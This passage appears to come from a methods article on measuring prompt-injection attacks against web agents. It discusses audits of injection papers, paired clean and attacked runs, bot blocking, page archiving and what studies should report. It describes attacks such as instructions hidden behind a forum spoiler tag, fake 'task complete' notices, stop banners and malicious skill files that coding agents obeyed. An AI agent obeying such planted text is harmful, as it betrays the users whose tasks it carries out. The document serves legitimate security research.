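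Publishing a result can also change the setting. Several online communities changed their moderation after a draft of the WARP paper appeared, and the draft may have been part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues say the communities were responding to spam they had found, but the publicity seems to have helped at least one subreddit about medical supplements recognize what was happening. A researcher who planted comments there now would face stricter moderators than an attacker did before the draft, so a low survival rate for those comments wouldn't contradict an earlier, higher one.

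### An audit of six injection papers

Saban's June 2026 paper includes an audit of six earlier papers on attacks against agents that operate browsers or computers. For each one, he asks whether the attacked model is still available, whether the exact injection text was released, and how newer models respond to hand-written imitations of the attack.

He rates none of the six as fully reproducible. Two get a "no" and three get "partial". The sixth, RL-Hammer, can be repeated only by running the model trained to write its injections, because that model produces odd text that nobody would think of writing by hand.

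Some of the audit's claims are doubtful. Saban writes that four of the six papers combine a retired model with unreleased text, but his table lists only WASP's target model as simply unavailable. He also writes in his appendix that both models attacked in RedTeamCUA, one of the papers he rates "no", can still be used. His verdict on WASP needs qualifying too, because other researchers have since run its tests on newer models. The test can therefore be repeated, even if nobody can repeat the original result on the original model.

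The audit's best-known number, 793 episodes, refers to Saban's own new tests on eight self-hosted websites. An episode is one run of an agent on one task. Of the 793, 564 were short reading tasks with two older models, and only 158 used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. With those two models, Saban reports no successful attacks in 140 episodes, after leaving out one faulty task. (The 140 apparently include four episodes without any attack, which hardly affects the result.)

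This zero doesn't show that the earlier papers were wrong, because Saban changed both the wording and the model, and either change could have stopped the attacks. He had planned a direct comparison on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a target in two of the papers, but Anthropic retired the model first. He also ran each of the ten templates imitating published attacks only four times, once per task on two tasks with each of two models, for 40 episodes in total. Zero successes in four runs is compatible with a true success rate above 50%.

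Saban believes wording explains most of the gap. He also had a program add random strings to the injections and keep whatever worked, with up to five attempts per case. This attack failed in all 100 runs, but he notes that trained attackers like RL-Hammer are much stronger and make far more attempts.

He came closest to a true rerun with VPI-Bench, a set of web pages with malicious pop-ups, emails and chat messages that another group had published. He used the pages unchanged, but he tested the newer models and counted any step toward the attacker's goal. The models took such a step in 1 of 30 runs with pop-ups and 5 of 20 with emails or messages. The original group had counted only attacks that fully succeeded, and reported rates of 51% to 100% on older Claude models, depending on the site.

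### Two faulty scores in the audit

GPT-4o, one of the older models, seems to have an attack success rate of 17% on longer tasks, or one success in six runs. The attack was a notice claiming that the task was already complete, and it counted as a success when the agent stopped early. But GPT-4o completed none of the longer tasks, with or without an attack, because it kept clicking the same spot and never typed anything. Saban calls the 17% an artefact, since the attack disrupted a task that would have failed anyway.

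The faulty task he left out required the agent to read a bank balance. The answer key listed $12,450, but at some point during the tests the page began to show $8,432.67, so agents that read the balance correctly got no credit. The researcher ran this site himself. Self-hosting prevents outsiders from changing a page, but the page can still stop matching the scoring program.

Leaving out this task also removed the only two successful attacks on the newer models. In both, the agent obeyed a banner telling it to stop and never gave a balance. The wrong answer key made the task scores useless, but it may not have affected the attack scores. Saban reports both results, 0 of 140 without the task and 2 of 158 with it. Either way, the true rate for these attacks is probably below 5%.

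His results on new material are a reason for caution about the third kind of check. The same two models that resisted his web pages were easy to attack through "skill files", documents that tell a coding agent how to do a job. The best hand-written file succeeded in 40 of 40 runs against Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. A model that resists hand-written injections in web pages can therefore still be vulnerable to them elsewhere.

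### Finding where a run failed

A second client, meaning another browser that opens the same page at about the same time, can help separate removal from blocking. The researcher compares what it finds with the text that the agent's language model received:

| Second client finds the comment | Agent's input holds the comment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Exposure |
| Yes | No | The site blocked the agent or sent it another version, or the agent didn't read far enough |
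| No | No | Someone removed the comment, or the site failed |
| No | Yes | A stored copy, cloaking, or a removal between the two visits |

The site may also block the second client, which looks like a removal unless the researcher inspects the returned page. The client has to search the page's code as well as its visible text. Brave's Reddit comment put the instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. Comet read them without clicking, so a check of only the visible text would have missed the injection.

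The agent's log is enough to identify the cause in most cases, provided it contains exactly what the model received. A saved copy of the page can't replace it, because the model may have received only part of the page. Saban's software gave the model a screenshot and a text outline of each page but cut the outline off after 4,000 characters, so an injection near the end of a long page could be in the saved copy but missing from the outline. To rule this out as the reason for his zeros, Saban placed some injections near the top, and those failed too.

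Makers of commercial agents often don't give outsiders such a log. Zhang and colleagues could see only the sources that OpenAI's and Google's deep-research agents cited. User posts made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's agent and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's. The gap may reflect a difference in exposure, but an agent can read a page without citing it. Researchers can report an end-to-end ASR for these products but usually can't calculate a conditional one.

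### Running with and without the injection

Agents can behave differently from one run to the next, and live pages add more variation. Pairing each attacked run with a clean run of the same task at the same time shows how much would have gone wrong without the attack.

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually large set of pairs. Each pair has the same agent, task and random seed, a number that sets the starting point for the agent's random choices. The study tested seven versions of a small web agent on 150 form-filling tasks. One language model simulated the web pages, and another judged whether the agent had completed the user's task. The table shows the results for 9,449 pairs.

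| | Attacked run completes the task | Attacked run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run completes the task | 48.9% | 29.1% |
| Clean run fails | 5.5% | 16.6% |

In 29.1% of the pairs, the agent succeeded without an attack and failed with one. The reverse happened in 5.5%. Injections rarely help an agent finish its work, so Hashmi and colleagues treat this second group as a measure of variation between runs. The same variation must also have caused some of the failures in the first group. Subtracting 5.5 from 29.1 leaves a net loss of 23.6 percentage points, which is also the difference between the overall completion rates, 78.0% without attacks and 54.4% with them.

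Two separate averages would have given the same estimate, but pairing has other benefits. On a live site, both runs in a pair get roughly the same page and the same bot filter, so a change in April affects both. The pairs also show how unreliable single runs are. When the clean run failed, the attacked run succeeded about a quarter of the time (5.5 out of 22.1), so one failure is weak evidence that an agent can't do a task.

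These figures measure disrupted tasks, not ASR, because Hashmi and colleagues didn't check whether the attacker's goal was achieved. It is also uncertain how often the agent was exposed to an injection, because the attacking program could skip it. Depending on its version, the program injected something in only 66.5% to 81.0% of the attacked runs. For the final version of the agent, the gap between clean and attacked completion rates was 23.9 percentage points over all attacked runs and 31.9 points over those in which the program requested an injection. Because the program selected those runs, they may also have differed from the other attacked runs in other ways.

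Pairing is harder on a real forum because every visitor to the grinder thread gets the planted comment. The researcher could use two similar threads, plant the injection in one and a harmless comment of the same length in the other, and swap the comments halfway through. The threads will still differ somewhat. Running two agents at once also doubles the number of requests, which may trigger more bot checks.

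Bot blocking is easier to study with paired visits, because nobody has to plant anything. Gundelach and colleagues opened each site with four browsers from the same network address, in shuffled order and within a short time. Of the 6,936 sites that answered Chromium both with and without a visible window, 772 refused only the browser without a window and 14 refused only the one with a window. For Firefox, the counts were 15 and 12. Chance alone would produce counts of about 12 to 15, so nearly all of the 772 refusals must come from the missing window. If the researchers had tested one browser in February and the other in June, changes on the sites could have explained some of the difference.

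### Saving what the page did

Researchers can reanalyze saved pages, but reloading one doesn't always recreate the original visit. Common archive formats such as HAR and WARC store what the servers sent. To study how the page behaved, a researcher has to load the stored files into a browser and run the scripts again.

*Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebREC, an alternative to HAR and WARC files. WebREC is a modified version of Chromium that also records what the page does during the visit, including each change to its content and the script that caused it. To compare the three formats, the researchers recorded single visits to popular sites in all of them at once and counted how often the pages used certain browser functions. Across 8,150 sites, WebREC's counts differed from those from the live visit by an average of 0.7%. The average differences were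 13.9% for pages replayed from HAR files and 13.3% for pages replayed from WARC files.

A replayed page can behave differently from the live one partly because it can't contact the servers it depends on. Hantke and colleagues found that sites with Cloudflare's bot protection tended to do less when replayed, and an advertisement that had loaded on the live page appeared only as a static logo. An injection in that advertisement would be missing from the replay. An older page may also behave differently in a current browser, even if the archive is complete. For example, Chromium has refused to load insecure scripts on secure pages since 2015.

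The 13% counts function calls, not words, so it isn't an error rate for injection tests. A forum thread stored as plain HTML might replay perfectly, while one that fetches its comments from a server on request might replay with no comments. WebREC's lower figure also comes from reading a record of the original visit, which is easier than recreating the visit.

If the March agent opened only the first page of the thread, the archive has no second page for a new agent to open. Researchers can use the archive to rerun the test from the moment of exposure, but not to test whether the new agent would have found the thread. Archives can also be difficult to share. Gundelach and colleagues withheld their screenshots for copyright reasons, and a forum thread contains other people's posts.

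### Inserting text in transit and self-hosting

Researchers can leave the site unchanged and insert the injection into its content on the way to the agent, as Zhang and colleagues did with search results. This removes moderation from the test but keeps live search and blocking. It also provides a natural check, because no report named the invented product when the search didn't return the altered page.

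To do this, the researcher must control the connection between the agent and the web. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test OpenAI's and Google's deep-research agents this way, because those agents fetch pages on the companies' own servers. The researcher must also decide where the text appears. Zhang and colleagues put it at the end of each page, which they consider the worst place for an attacker. A real forum might have moved a popular comment to the top. The pages and search results are still live, so a rerun a year later will get different ones.

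Self-hosted sites are the best choice when another team needs to repeat the whole test. WASP and *MUZZLE* (2026), which adapts its injections to the agent it attacks, both use them. Researchers can restore every page to the same state before each run, and another team can install the same sites a year later. But the sites lack moderation and bot blocking, and the other team may no longer be able to use the same agent.

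### Using an old agent as an anchor

When a live test can't be held constant, rerunning an unchanged agent can show how much the setting has changed. Suppose an old agent has an end-to-end ASR of 30% in March and 18% in September, when a new agent scores 12%. The new agent's rate is 6 percentage points lower than the old agent's September rate. Comparing it with the old agent's March rate would give a reduction of 18 points.

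The old agent didn't change, but its rate still fell by 12 points, so that drop must come from moderation, drift, blocking or chance. The new agent can account for only the remaining 6 points, from 18% to 12%.

This assumes that the changes since March would have lowered both agents' rates by the same number of points, in which case the new agent would have scored 24% in March. If the changes instead removed the same proportion of each agent's successes, the new agent would have scored 20% in March, because the old agent kept 60% of its rate (it fell from 30% to 18%). The new agent's advantage in March would then have been 10 points. The 6 points are the gap under September's conditions.

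Selective blocking breaks both versions of the assumption. Suppose that in March the old agent received the comment in 75% of its runs and obeyed it in 40% of those, which gives 30%. In September it still obeys 40% of the time, but receives the comment in only 45% of runs. The new agent's 12% could arise in any of these ways:

| How the forum treats the new agent | Exposure | Compliance after exposure | End-to-end ASR |
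|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the old agent | 45% | 27% | 12% |
| Blocks it more often | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Blocks it less often | 75% | 16% | 12% |

If the forum blocks the new agent more often than the old one, that blocking may explain the entire 6-point difference, and the new agent may be no more resistant. If the forum blocks the new agent less often, the real improvement is much larger than 6 points. Exposure logs for both agents would show which case applies.

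Chance also affects the results. With 100 runs per agent in September, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 points in the old agent's favor to 16 in the new one's. Distinguishing a 6-point gap from zero would take roughly 270 runs per agent.

The anchor has to stay available and unchanged, which rules out many commercial products. Hashmi and colleagues warn that the company behind a model they used as an attacker may change the version it serves. An agent built on a model that researchers can download and keep is a safer choice. However, the forum may treat that agent differently from the commercial agents people use, which would reintroduce selective blocking.

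### What to report

Gundelach and colleagues point out that the silence about blocking in 83% of the papers they reviewed is ambiguous, since the researchers may have met no blocks, failed to report them, or quietly dropped the blocked sites. A live injection study can avoid this by reporting:

- the date and time of every run, and any known change to the site or the agent during the test
- the agent's version, browser, network, location and login state
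- the exact injected text, where it stood on the page, and how old the account that posted it was
- how long the text stayed public, and how the researcher checked
- the number of runs started, blocked, failed for other reasons, exposed and successful, and every exclusion with its reason
- the results of clean runs, and of an unchanged older agent if the study compares dates
- which records of the agent's input the researcher saved, and who can use them
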